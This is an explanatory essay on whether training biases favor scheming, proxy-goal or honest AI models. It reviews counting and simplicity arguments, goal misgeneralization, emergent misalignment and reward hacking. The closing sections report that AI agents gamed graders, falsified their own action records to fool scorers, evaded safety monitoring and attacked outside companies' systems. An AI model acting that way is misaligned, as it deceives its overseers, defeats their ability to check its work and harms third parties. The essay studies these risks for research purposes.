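These cases have encouraged a hypothesis, common among researchers who study the insides of networks, that deep learning works because it is a tractable form of *program synthesis*. On this view, training searches for simple programs that explain the data, where a program is anything built from small operations that each use only a few inputs. The ideal version of this search, *Solomonoff induction*, weights every possible program by its length, favoring shorter ones. No computer can carry it out, and even the known approximations take exponential time.

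The hypothesis would explain why the same network can memorize random labels yet generalize from real ones, since a short program underlies real data but not random labels. It would also explain why networks with different architectures often develop similar internal representations, because they would be converging on similar programs.

Its supporters acknowledge two large gaps. The first is the lack of a definition of a program for networks with continuous weights. A program can't be just the function it computes, because a lookup table and the Fourier method can compute the same function. But if the program depends on the weights, they can change smoothly from running one program to running another, with no obvious point where the first becomes the second. Neurons that never become active may help here, because a network that contains them behaves like a smaller one, so a smooth change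 in the weights can add or remove a part.

The second gap is the lack of an explanation for how small local steps could find a good program among so many. One suggestion is that simple programs are intermediate steps toward more complex ones, so gradient descent can build a program piece by piece. Staircase functions fit this well, but long parities do not, because gradient descent struggles to learn them even though short programs can compute them. The hypothesis can hold only if "simple" means something like "easy to assemble in useful stages", and we would then need an independent way to tell which programs those are.

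Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) raise a different doubt in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They compared networks that draw the same picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and outputting its color. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors with no target in mind chose images they liked and the site produced mutated versions. The researchers used SGD to train the others to reproduce the finished Picbreeder images.

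The evolved network and the SGD network produced almost identical images, but their internal representations differed. In the evolved network for a skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the SGD network, changing a single weight tended to warp unrelated parts of the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*, meaning that the network computes one regularity in several disconnected places and mixes it up with others. They suggest that large models may have the same flaw, which would make them worse at generalizing and at learning new things.

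The skull shows that a correct output need not come from a well-organized program, but it is limited evidence about SGD in general. The comparison covers three images, and each network had to reproduce only one, with every pixel supplied. That task doesn't reward a network for representing the mouth as a unit. The modular addition networks, which were trained with weight decay and had to answer pairs they had never seen, developed a much tidier structure.

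The two groups also differed in their history, not only in their optimizer. Picbreeder's networks started small and produced a long series of other images that people found interesting before they produced the skull, while the SGD networks were trained on the finished skull from the start. The tidy structure may come from that history. If so, gradient descent might also produce it with a better sequence of training tasks.

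## What do these biases predict about a model's goals?

A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. The Sokoban network, which plans its pushes before making them, comes close to being one, and its goal is easy to identify. A more capable model's goal could be much harder to identify, because training rewards behavior, and very different goals can lead to the same behavior.

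Suppose developers train a model to collect gold coins in a video game where the coin is always at the right-hand edge of the screen. At least three kinds of model would do well:

- One has the *intended goal* of collecting coins.
- One has a *proxy goal*, which went along with coins in training but differs from them. It might head for the right-hand edge, or pursue a high reward for its own sake.
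- One is a *schemer*. It has some long-term goal of its own, knows that it is in training, and collects coins so that the developers will deploy it and leave its goal alone.

Moving the coin would expose the model that heads for the edge, but not the schemer, which understands what the developers want and does it. If the candidates behave the same way in training, the outcome depends on training's biases toward some solutions that fit the data over others.

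### Color or shape?

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, illustrates the problem with a classifier. In training, one class of shapes is all blue and the other is all red, so either color or shape is enough to tell them apart. When the colors are swapped, Hubinger says, the network always classifies by color. The question is whether a similar bias favors schemers or honest models.

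The analogy is partly fair, because the networks Shah and colleagues trained also relied on the simplest feature and ignored better ones. But researchers can test which of two visual features a network learns more easily by training it on each, and no one has a comparable ranking of goals.

Hubinger therefore works through two cases. With high *path dependence*, the final model depends on chance and on the order in which it learned things. With low path dependence, similar training runs end at much the same solution. The evidence for high path dependence includes copies of BERT that did equally well on their training task but generalized very differently. The evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, and the finding by Mingard and colleagues that SGD picks a given function about as often as random sampling does. Hubinger leans slightly toward low path dependence.

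Later results suggest that path dependence varies with the task and the training recipe, so neither high nor low path dependence is likely to hold for all of deep learning. Li, Guo and Andreas found that models trained on the same task each settled on one of two methods. Das and colleagues found that the scale of the starting weights mattered a great deal under some training recipes and hardly at all under others.

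Both of Hubinger's cases assume training so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what the developers want. This assumption leaves open how that understanding comes to guide the model's actions.

### If the path matters

Hubinger distinguishes two kinds of model with the intended goal. An *internally aligned* model has the goal built in, while a *corrigibly aligned* model has a pointer to it, which amounts to "find out what the developers want and do that". Both kinds, and the schemer, develop from a model that has rough proxies and is learning more about the world.

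To become internally aligned, the model must perfect its proxies before it understands the training process. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely for complex goals, because each refinement of a proxy brings a smaller gain than the last, and on hard tasks most of the early gains come from learning about the world. A very simple objective, such as predicting text, could be an exception.

The corrigible path replaces the proxies with a pointer to the model's own knowledge of what the developers want. Pointing at exactly the right thing is difficult. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees usually follows its mother, but not if a human raises it. Training has to correct each such error in the pointer, which makes the path long.

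On the path to scheming, by contrast, training only has to turn an existing proxy into a long-term goal. If a model's goal is to get coins indefinitely, and it has learned that it is in training, then doing whatever training rewards serves that goal. The model immediately starts using everything it has learned about what the developers want, including the parts its proxies get wrong. Its performance then no longer depends on which long-term goal it has, so Hubinger expects the goal to stay fixed.

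That last step is doubtful because once the goal stops affecting the loss, the loss no longer keeps it from changing, while regularization continues to act on the weights. In the modular addition networks, weight decay removed memorized answers after training accuracy was perfect. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, raises the possibility that a schemer's goal would drift in this way. If so, playing along in training would be a poor way to protect the goal, and the model would have less reason to scheme.

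### If only the destination matters

Assuming low path dependence, Hubinger compares the finished algorithms. If each consists of a world model, a planning procedure and a goal, they differ in complexity mainly in their goals, because they all need about the same world model and planning procedure. A model with the intended goal has to encode that goal in full or point to it accurately, while a schemer can have any long-term goal, such as making paperclips. The schemer's advantage therefore grows with the complexity of the intended goal.

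There is essentially one way to have exactly the intended goal, several ways to point to it, and a huge number of long-term goals that would motivate scheming.

The *strict counting argument*, as Carlsmith calls it, is the inference from this count that SGD will probably select a schemer. Carlsmith does not rely on it. The argument assumes SGD is equally likely to pick any goal that gets a high reward. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we still can't say much about where Bob will eat without knowing which food he prefers.

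The count also ignores how strongly training selects among goals. Suppose there were 2<sup>100</sup> schemers' goals for every other goal. Carlsmith points out that if each step of gradient descent could halve the number of candidates, 100 steps would overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. But training can selectively remove schemers only if something distinguishes them from other models. If a schemer and an honest model behave identically on the training data, the loss doesn't distinguish them. Selection against schemers would have to come from an implicit bias, or scheming would have to lower performance in some way.

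Carlsmith gives more weight to a *hazy counting argument*, which holds that many goals would lead to scheming, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless there is a good account of why training would avoid them all. Based on this and other considerations, Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that standard methods would produce a schemer, assuming the model is goal-directed, is somewhat better than humans, and understands its own situation. The estimate is a personal judgment, not a calculation.

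Carlsmith distinguishes two ways simplicity could affect which goals a model learns. A simpler goal might *contribute to reward* by leaving more parameters free for other work. Or training might favor simplicity as an *extra criterion*, even between models with equal reward, which is what an implicit bias does by definition.

A schemer's simpler goal seems to contribute almost nothing to reward. Carlsmith supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to store 10,000 concepts like honesty, which comes to a million parameters each. A schemer can't save that million, because it still needs the concept of honesty to act honest. It saves only on the parameters that turn a stored concept into a goal. If the model has 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, 50 bits can pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

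As an extra criterion, 50 bits might matter a great deal. If the description-length bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues used applied to goals, and if each bit halved the highest possible probability, 50 bits would lower that maximum by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>. Both are large assumptions, and the bound is only an upper limit. No one knows the actual size of the disadvantage, but Hubinger, who also measures it in bits, thinks that 10 bits might be easy to overcome while 10,000 could require a different kind of training.

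If simplicity bias were strong and "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training should tend to produce schemers with that goal, even if the training tasks involved only gold coins. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe, and most accounts of scheming instead describe goals related to the training tasks.

### The cost of extra reasoning

A schemer has to do some reasoning that other models can skip. It must work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and it must keep checking whether it is time to stop cooperating. If it sabotages its developers' work, it must also hide the sabotage.

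Carlsmith supposes that a network performs up to 10,000 sequential operations per input and that deciding to go along with training takes ten of them, or 0.1%. Even if a simpler goal saved a million parameters, that would be only 0.0001% of a trillion-parameter network, so Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning probably uses a larger share of the network's resources than the simpler goal saves. The comparison is rough, because no one knows how many parameters are equivalent to one operation. Either effect could also be too small to influence training.

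A joint preference for short and fast programs gives a cleaner argument against scheming. Consider three toy programs that perform equally well in training:

| Program | What it stores | What it does for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | The intended goal | Plans for that goal |
| Fast schemer | The intended goal, its own goal, and a test for whether it is still in training | Runs the test, then plans |
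| Slow schemer | Its own simple goal | Works out that it should play along and what the developers want, then plans |

The fast schemer is both longer and slower than the honest program, so any mix of preferences for short and fast programs favors the honest one. The slow schemer may be shorter than the honest program, but it is slower. Suppose it is 1,000 bits shorter and takes ten more steps. Training then favors the honest program if it penalizes each extra step more heavily than 100 extra bits.

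The argument's weak point is that no one has measured that exchange rate. In an ordinary transformer, every input passes through every layer, so an algorithm gains nothing by finishing early, and extra steps matter only if they displace useful ones. With written reasoning, however, developers can limit the length or reward brevity. Hubinger suggests that this would discourage scheming on easy inputs, which can be answered in a few steps, but perhaps not on inputs that need a lot of reasoning anyway.

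Hubinger also doubts that developers could strongly favor speed without hurting performance. Hubinger cites a translation experiment in which the networks just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new text, and treats the smallest network that fits the data as the fastest. But the experiment varied the size of the network's internal representation, which changes how much it can compute in parallel, whereas a schemer's extra reasoning takes more steps in sequence. Carlsmith also measures simplicity by the number of parameters, so the same result could be evidence against favoring simplicity instead of speed.

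The argument from speed does not apply to proxy goals. For example, a model trained to guard a diamond while cameras check its work might learn to fool the cameras. It would then directly pursue what training rewarded, with no second, hidden goal to slow it down.

### What should be counted?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the counting argument because similar reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999<sup>99,999,008</sup> functions fit the training data. Almost all of these functions are useless on new problems, yet trained networks generalize.

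Gradient descent usually avoids functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, even though networks can express them. Belrose and Pope describe networks that researchers deliberately trained to do badly on new data. These networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. They were often close, in weight space, to a normally trained network that scored 98.5%. Belrose and Pope conclude that the counting argument for scheming rests on a faulty *principle of indifference*, which assigns every possibility the same probability when there is no known reason to favor one. They put the chance that scheming emerges by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

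The parody works against an argument that counts functions but fails against one that counts weight settings. Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of weights, a general rule for addition fixes 100 of them, and a table of memorized answers fixes 600. The rule leaves 900 bits free and the table leaves 400, so 2<sup>500</sup> times as many settings implement the rule. Counting weight settings therefore predicts generalization, which agrees with the experiments in which Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random.

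In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are the same argument, since a short specification leaves more bits that can take any value. He adds that every goal is compatible with good performance in training if the model can scheme. This supports the form of the counting argument but does not establish its conclusion, because no one has estimated what share of weight settings would produce schemers, and Peleg and Hein showed that SGD does not sample weight settings evenly.

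An overfitted network fails on new examples of the same kind as its training data, while a schemer would pass them. Deep learning's success on test data is therefore direct evidence against overfitting, but it is evidence against scheming only if the bias that prevents overfitting also prevents scheming.

Belrose and Pope offer two reasons to think that training is unlikely to produce a scheming model. First, deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming needs. This argument is weaker for models that write their reasoning down. Second, training favors low-frequency functions, but a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to a subtle sign that it has escaped supervision.

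Experiments have found this preference, but they measured it with respect to a network's input. Changing a few words in a text can greatly change how a language model represents it. A schemer also doesn't need to switch its behavior during training, so gradient descent never has to fit the sharp change. The switch could come from general reasoning that the model learned for other purposes.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) applies Bertrand's paradox to the debate about models' goals. The paradox shows why any count of possibilities must specify the space it covers. For example, the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we pick two random endpoints on the circle, 1/2 if we pick a random midpoint along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick a random midpoint anywhere in the disc.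 Goals raise the same difficulty, because we could count them by their English descriptions, by program length or by the weights that implement them.

One reader objected that friendly goals would be rare in almost any reasonable space. The author replied that most possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would presumably produce something without legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. We can therefore use a count of possible outcomes to estimate how much selection a rare outcome requires, but not to predict whether selection will produce it.

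Each argument depends on a different quantity, and none of these quantities has been measured for goals:

| Argument | Quantity it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A schemer's goal is shorter | Length of the code for the goal | None from trained models |
| A schemer's goal uses fewer parameters | Parameters needed to turn a known concept into a goal | Rough estimates |
| Schemers are more numerous | Share of weight settings that give each kind of goal | Measurements for small classifiers, but not for goals |
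| Scheming is slower | Extra steps, and what each costs | Rough estimates of the steps, none of the price |
| Scheming requires sudden changes | Sensitivity of the output to the input | Measurements for simple functions, but not for scheming |

### Many drives instead of one goal

These comparisons mostly assume that a model has one goal, stored separately from the skills that serve it. Belrose and Pope argue instead that a model learns many heuristics that apply in particular contexts, and that "goal" is a label people attach to the resulting behavior.

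Belrose and Pope argue that even an explicit internal objective need not become the goal of the whole system. In their example, a hospital program uses a language model to propose many plans for an operation and a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk. As the number of proposals grows, they expect plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but not plans to blackmail the hospital. The example shows that searching harder doesn't always make a system pursue ambitious goals coherently, but it covers only a simple kind of search. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, changing the internal plan changed the agent's later actions.

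*Shard theory*, developed by Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and others, describes in more detail how a model could learn many drives instead of a single goal. When an action earns a reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to it, so that they are more active in similar situations. A cleaning robot might acquire a drive to grab trash whenever it sees some nearby. After many such updates, it has a collection of drives, or *shards*, none of which has to be a drive for reward. The arithmetic heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models have a similar structure, although they are skills, not motives.

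If shard theory is right, counting complete goals is the wrong way to estimate how likely scheming is, and a model might scheme in some contexts but not in others. A schemer might also perform worse than a model that values the task itself. Carlsmith compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one who loves stacking bricks and one who wants the money for something else. The first may develop better habits and tastes for the work. Carlsmith considers this argument speculative and gives it little weight.

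*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) tries to cover both single goals and collections of drives. It treats a motivation as any pattern inside the model that favors actions predicted to lead to some result. A motivation gains influence if it causes behavior that leads training to strengthen it. To predict which motivations will survive, one draws a causal diagram from the model's actions through the reward to the model's deployment.

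Take a coding model whose reward combines the number of tests it passes with a score from another model. Three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum:

- *Fitness-seekers* pursue the reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected.
- Schemers pursue something that being selected would later help them get.
- A suitable mixture of narrow drives can cover every situation that comes up in training.

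The intended motivation often earns less reward. If some of the tests contain errors, a model that writes correct code will fail them, while a model motivated only to pass will not. But training rarely optimizes behavior to the maximum, so a less rewarded motivation can survive if it was likely from the start. Selection also can't distinguish among the three motivations that earn full reward, so the behavioral selection model relies on simplicity, speed and counting arguments, all of which are uncertain. One reader objected that counting is not a valid argument without an account of what networks are biased toward. Another comment was that speed should count as part of selection, because slowness can hurt a motivation only by lowering its reward.

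Some tests could remove reward-seekers but leave schemers and some other fitness-seekers behind. For example, developers might offer a high reward for openly harmful behavior to see whether the model accepts it. A model that cares only about reward would accept and reveal itself. A schemer that wants to be deployed would refuse, and so would a fitness-seeker that cares about being selected and not about the reward itself. A schemer may still give itself away if it misjudges whether it is being tested.

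Later work has concentrated on fitness-seekers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward-seeking is a natural outcome because it is a simple goal that doesn't require extra instrumental reasoning, and that the same is true of several related motives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes current models' misalignment as increasingly similar to fitness-seeking, and describes fitness-seeking as safer in many ways than classic scheming. If a schemer's extra reasoning is any disadvantage in training, fitness-seekers have an advantage over schemers, as honest models do.

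### Does each part of scheming help on its own?

Gradient descent can fail to reach a solution even when it is simple, fast and implemented by many parameter settings. Scheming needs at least three parts: the ability to plan, knowledge of the training process, and a goal that extends beyond training. If these parts improved performance only in combination, gradient descent would face the same obstacle it faces in learning a parity function. The theorems on staged learning suggest a way around this obstacle, but no experiment has tested whether they apply to goals.

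Let p, k and g, each between 0 and 1, stand for the strength of the planning, the knowledge and the long-term goal. If the only reward were the product pkg, and each part started at 0.01, the slope for each part would be just 0.0001. Now suppose that planning and knowledge also help separately:

reward = p + k + pkg

Training then raises p and k independently of g, and when both are near 1, the slope for g is also near 1. This has the same form as a merged staircase, in which simple terms make a complex one learnable.

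Planning clearly helps with many tasks, and knowledge of training probably does too. As Hubinger notes, a language model has to know about machine learning to predict papers on the subject, and a model that acts in the world needs to understand its own situation. So two of the three parts of scheming could develop before scheming offers any advantage.

The long-term goal is the least certain part. Before the model understands training, such a goal can't raise reward, and it lowers reward whenever it leads the model to neglect the task at hand. Subtracting 0.2g from the reward to account for this gives g a slope of pk − 0.2, which is negative until the other parts are fairly strong. There may also be a threshold below which concern for the distant future changes none of the model's actions, so that g has a slope of zero there. Carlsmith raises a similar doubt about whether small changes that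 each improve the reward could turn another kind of model into a schemer.

Planning and knowledge also help a model that serves the developers' wishes or seeks reward directly, and neither of these requires a long-term goal. If either develops first, it may leave so little room for improvement that training doesn't push the model toward scheming. On the staged account, gradient descent can therefore reach scheming more easily than a parity function, but this doesn't make scheming more likely than the alternatives.

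Training can't directly teach the model to recognize the right moment to defect, because a successful schemer never defects in training and an unsuccessful one gets corrected. That skill would have to come from general abilities. Any special machinery for it would go unused during training, so weight decay might remove it. Relatedly, under the behavioral selection model, a schemer may gradually become a reward-seeker, because seeking reward is all it ever does. But if developers catch a schemer and retrain it, Hubinger thinks it would probably become more cautious rather than honest, because that would be a smaller change.

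Developers could also train the long-term goal directly, and Carlsmith expects them to have reasons to train models to pursue results over long periods. The goal would then increase reward by itself, so gradient descent could reinforce g without the other two parts already in place.

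## Which goals and heuristics has training been observed to produce?

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 for touching the coin. The training levels were randomly generated, so the agents couldn't simply memorize a route, but the coin was always next to a wall at the far right. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

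This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent still acts capably in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one that training rewarded. To distinguish it from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's behavior would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following an arbitrary set of responses. They calculated both probabilities for agents in a small grid. When an agent walked to the place where the goal used to be, its path was about eight million times more probable if it was pursuing a goal. When an agent had only memorized a route and got stuck, its path was about 20 times more probable if it was following arbitrary responses.

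A raw success rate can hide an agent's failure to pursue the intended goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a replication, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. The agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Describing the agent as having a single goal also turned out to be too simple. The training method uses an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts future reward. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. From the same data, the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to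 treat the coin as the goal.

In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so the supply of keys limited the score. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it had no use for half of them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it opened chests.

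A third experiment tested whether an agent would follow color or shape. The agent was trained to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This fits the preference for easy features found in image classifiers, but the test used only one pair of objects, so the agent may have preferred yellow in particular. Training an agent on a red gem and then offering it a yellow gem or a red line would separate the two explanations.

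These agents started from random weights, so their choices must reflect a bias in the network or the training method, not a pretrained model. To test whether ease of learning explains the coin result, one could train one agent to reach the end of the level and another to reach randomly placed coins, then compare how many steps each needs to learn its task. If the first learned no faster, that would be evidence against the explanation.

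More varied training data often fixed the problem. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralization. If an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it in about 55% of those randomized levels, it misses the coin in only about 0.9% of all training levels, so the training pressure against ignoring the coin is surprisingly small. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in mazes, where an agent that had to find cheese near the upper right corner kept using the location as a guide until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

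*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) repeats such tests with several training methods and mixtures of levels. Where agents scored badly on the true goal, they generally scored well on the proxy goal, even though training never used the proxy as a reward.

### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the best-known experiment of this kind in language models. Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned*, or further trained, models that already behaved well on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

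At least two lessons fit the training data: "write insecure code" and "behave badly". The models partly learned the second, although the first would have been enough to fit the data.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which they presented the same kind of insecure code as teaching material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared. Secure code did not produce the effect either, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The insecure code was nearly identical with and without the teaching context, so learning to write it can't be the whole cause. The model must have responded to what the examples implied about their author, which it could do only because earlier training had taught it what sort of person would slip a security hole into someone's program.

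That control does not always work, though. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the two versions of the code. The original model gave no misaligned answers. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version, so the educational version led to, if anything, more misalignment.

Some emergent misalignment may come from damage to earlier safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers produced broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues produced broad misalignment by training models to stop refusing requests in one narrow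 area.

The damaged-safety account is also incomplete. If fine-tuning only removed the safety training, the resulting model should behave like the original pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues found that the harmlessness scores of the fine-tuned and pretrained models usually differed, with an average correlation across questions of only about 0.3. Running the same fine-tuning on a pretrained model that never had safety training would be a useful control, because any increase in misbehavior could not come from forgetting that training.

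### Is the general lesson easier to learn?

A model could in principle learn to give bad advice only about money. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared this narrow solution with the general one. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the general solution is much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency (how low the loss gets for a given size of weight change) and stability (how well the solution survives random changes to the weights). This is as close as anyone has come to directly measuring which of two dispositions gradient descent reaches more easily.

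But easier from where? Fine-tuning starts from the weights of a pretrained model, and a solution is cheap if it is close to those weights. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model's misbehavior on topic i is

m<sub>i</sub> = G·g + n<sub>i</sub>

where g is a setting shared by all topics, n<sub>i</sub> is a setting for topic i alone, and G is the strength with which pretraining has connected the shared setting to behavior. All the settings start at zero, and training pushes m₁ to 1 on a single topic. In a linear model like this one, gradient descent finds the nearest solution, which gives other topics a misbehavior of G²/(G² + 1).

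| Strength of the shared setting, G | Change needed using g alone | Change needed using n₁ alone | Misbehavior on untrained topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.90 |

With G = 3, changing the shared setting by 0.33 brings the loss ½(m₁ − 1)² to zero, while changing n₁ by the same amount leaves a loss of 0.22. The general solution is therefore much more efficient than the one that changes n₁, but with G = 0.3 it is less efficient. The optimizer, the loss and the training example are the same in every row.

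The efficiency result shows that only a small change was needed to make the particular models tested misbehave broadly. It does not show that gradient descent generally favors broad dispositions, let alone bad ones. Repeating the measurement on models pretrained on much less text about villains and swindlers would show how much the result depends on the starting model.

Changing only the path that training takes seems to make little difference to whether a model becomes broadly misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 schedules for varying the step size while a model learned to give risky financial advice. None clearly combined an equally low training loss with better behavior on other topics. In most of the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, broad misalignment rose as the training loss fell. However, the schedules all started from the same model, so the results could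 reflect a feature of that model rather than a bias of gradient descent. The results also don't rule out a narrow solution that training would reach if the loss explicitly penalized changes on other topics.

### A persona that was already there

Nadaf looked more directly for the shared setting in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the network's internal activity reflected how the speaker was described. For each of four unrelated domains, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference, out of 5,120 dimensions. The directions for different domains overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

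Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while removing these directions from its activity at every step. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. In the opposite experiment, Nadaf added the directions to the original model's activity without fine-tuning, and up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

This is strong evidence that the pretrained model supplies much of the breadth. But the removal also abolished the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. In the calculation above, a model with G set to zero could still learn the bad advice through n₁. Nadaf's model did not learn it, so the intervention may have prevented the model from learning much from the data. A control that kept the bad financial advice while removing the broad misbehavior would be more convincing. The directions also come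 from a model that had already been instruction-trained, so they may not have originated in pretraining.

Flatness does not explain why training moves in this direction. Nadaf measured the curvature of the loss around the original model and found no flat direction in the corresponding part of weight space, where the curvature was about seven times that of a random comparison. In the calculation, too, the fine-tuning loss curves G² times as much along the shared setting as along the narrow one. A small move in a direction that strongly affects behavior can reduce the loss a lot.

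Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad data over four domains instead of one, and broad misalignment increased. Nadaf takes this as a sign that the model infers something about the author of the data, since bad advice on four subjects reveals more about a person than bad advice on one. But a bias toward small weight changes also predicts the increase, because one change to the shared setting replaces four separate changes. If training covers k topics, misbehavior on the others becomes kG²/(kG² + 1), so with G = 1 it rises from 0.5 for one topic to 0.8 for four.

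### What happens when cheating pays

In the coin game, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. Rewards can also be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but no better at answering correctly. Getting a high score without doing the task as intended is called *reward hacking*.

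Learning to reward hack can change a model's other behavior, much as learning to write insecure code can. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe a 2025 Anthropic result in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in the company's own training environments became misaligned more broadly. They studied the effect outside a company's production training and, as their title indicates, found some of it.

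In the largest such experiment so far, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) took a partly trained model the size of Claude Opus and continued its reinforcement learning on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. The resulting model cheated, and in simulations it also attacked outside companies' systems, interfered with its own reward, gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and tried to get around safety monitoring. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

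The same model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or where misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or concern for reward beyond the current task. This model is a reward-seeker with a short horizon, one of the candidates in the debate about scheming. The negative findings should be treated with some caution, because Qi and colleagues also report that ordinary behavioral tests hardly revealed that anything was wrong with the model.

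The earlier calculation may explain why 80 flawed environments would teach one broad motive instead of 80 separate tricks. Even with a weak shared setting of G = 0.3, the spread to untrained situations rises from 0.08 with one environment to 0.88 with 80. The motive "find out what the grader rewards" is useful in all of them, and a model that has read about graders and tests does not have to learn the idea from scratch. No one has measured G for such a model, so this is only a sketch of how data, pretraining and a bias toward small changes could combine.

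The starting checkpoint never carried out an unauthorized attack in the simulations, so the later training must have produced the change. Cheating during that training may not be the cause, since a long run of reinforcement learning could make a model more single-minded even if it earned every reward without cheating. The experiment lacks a control run to test this, in which the same checkpoint is trained for the same time on the same 80 environments with the loopholes closed.

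Anthropic ran a simplified replay of one of the 2026 incidents. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to hack rewards attacked an outside company in 38% of runs. Eight production models, also trained with reinforcement learning, never did. The production models differed from the variant in other ways too, so the reward-hacking training may not explain the whole difference.

OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader wants. Its definition of reward-seeking deliberately includes both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and schemers, which seek approval to protect some other aim. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* argues that current models probably aim only to please the grader. A test for scheming would have to give the model a choice between pleasing the grader and protecting the other aim it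 is suspected of having.

### Motives in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked, rather than getting the answers. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway.

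Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary under the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They put a lot of work into falsifying the records of their own actions, but in the cases METR examined, their stated purpose was always to fool the scorer. This behavior looks much more like reward-seeking than scheming.

A mixture of drives describes the agents' behavior better than a single goal, such as getting a high score. The agents helped each other on a shared message board, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not obviously do. Some of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances and so had little to lose, but METR also describes a general inclination to help "peers". The agents also joined the attack even though they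 recognized that it was outside their task.

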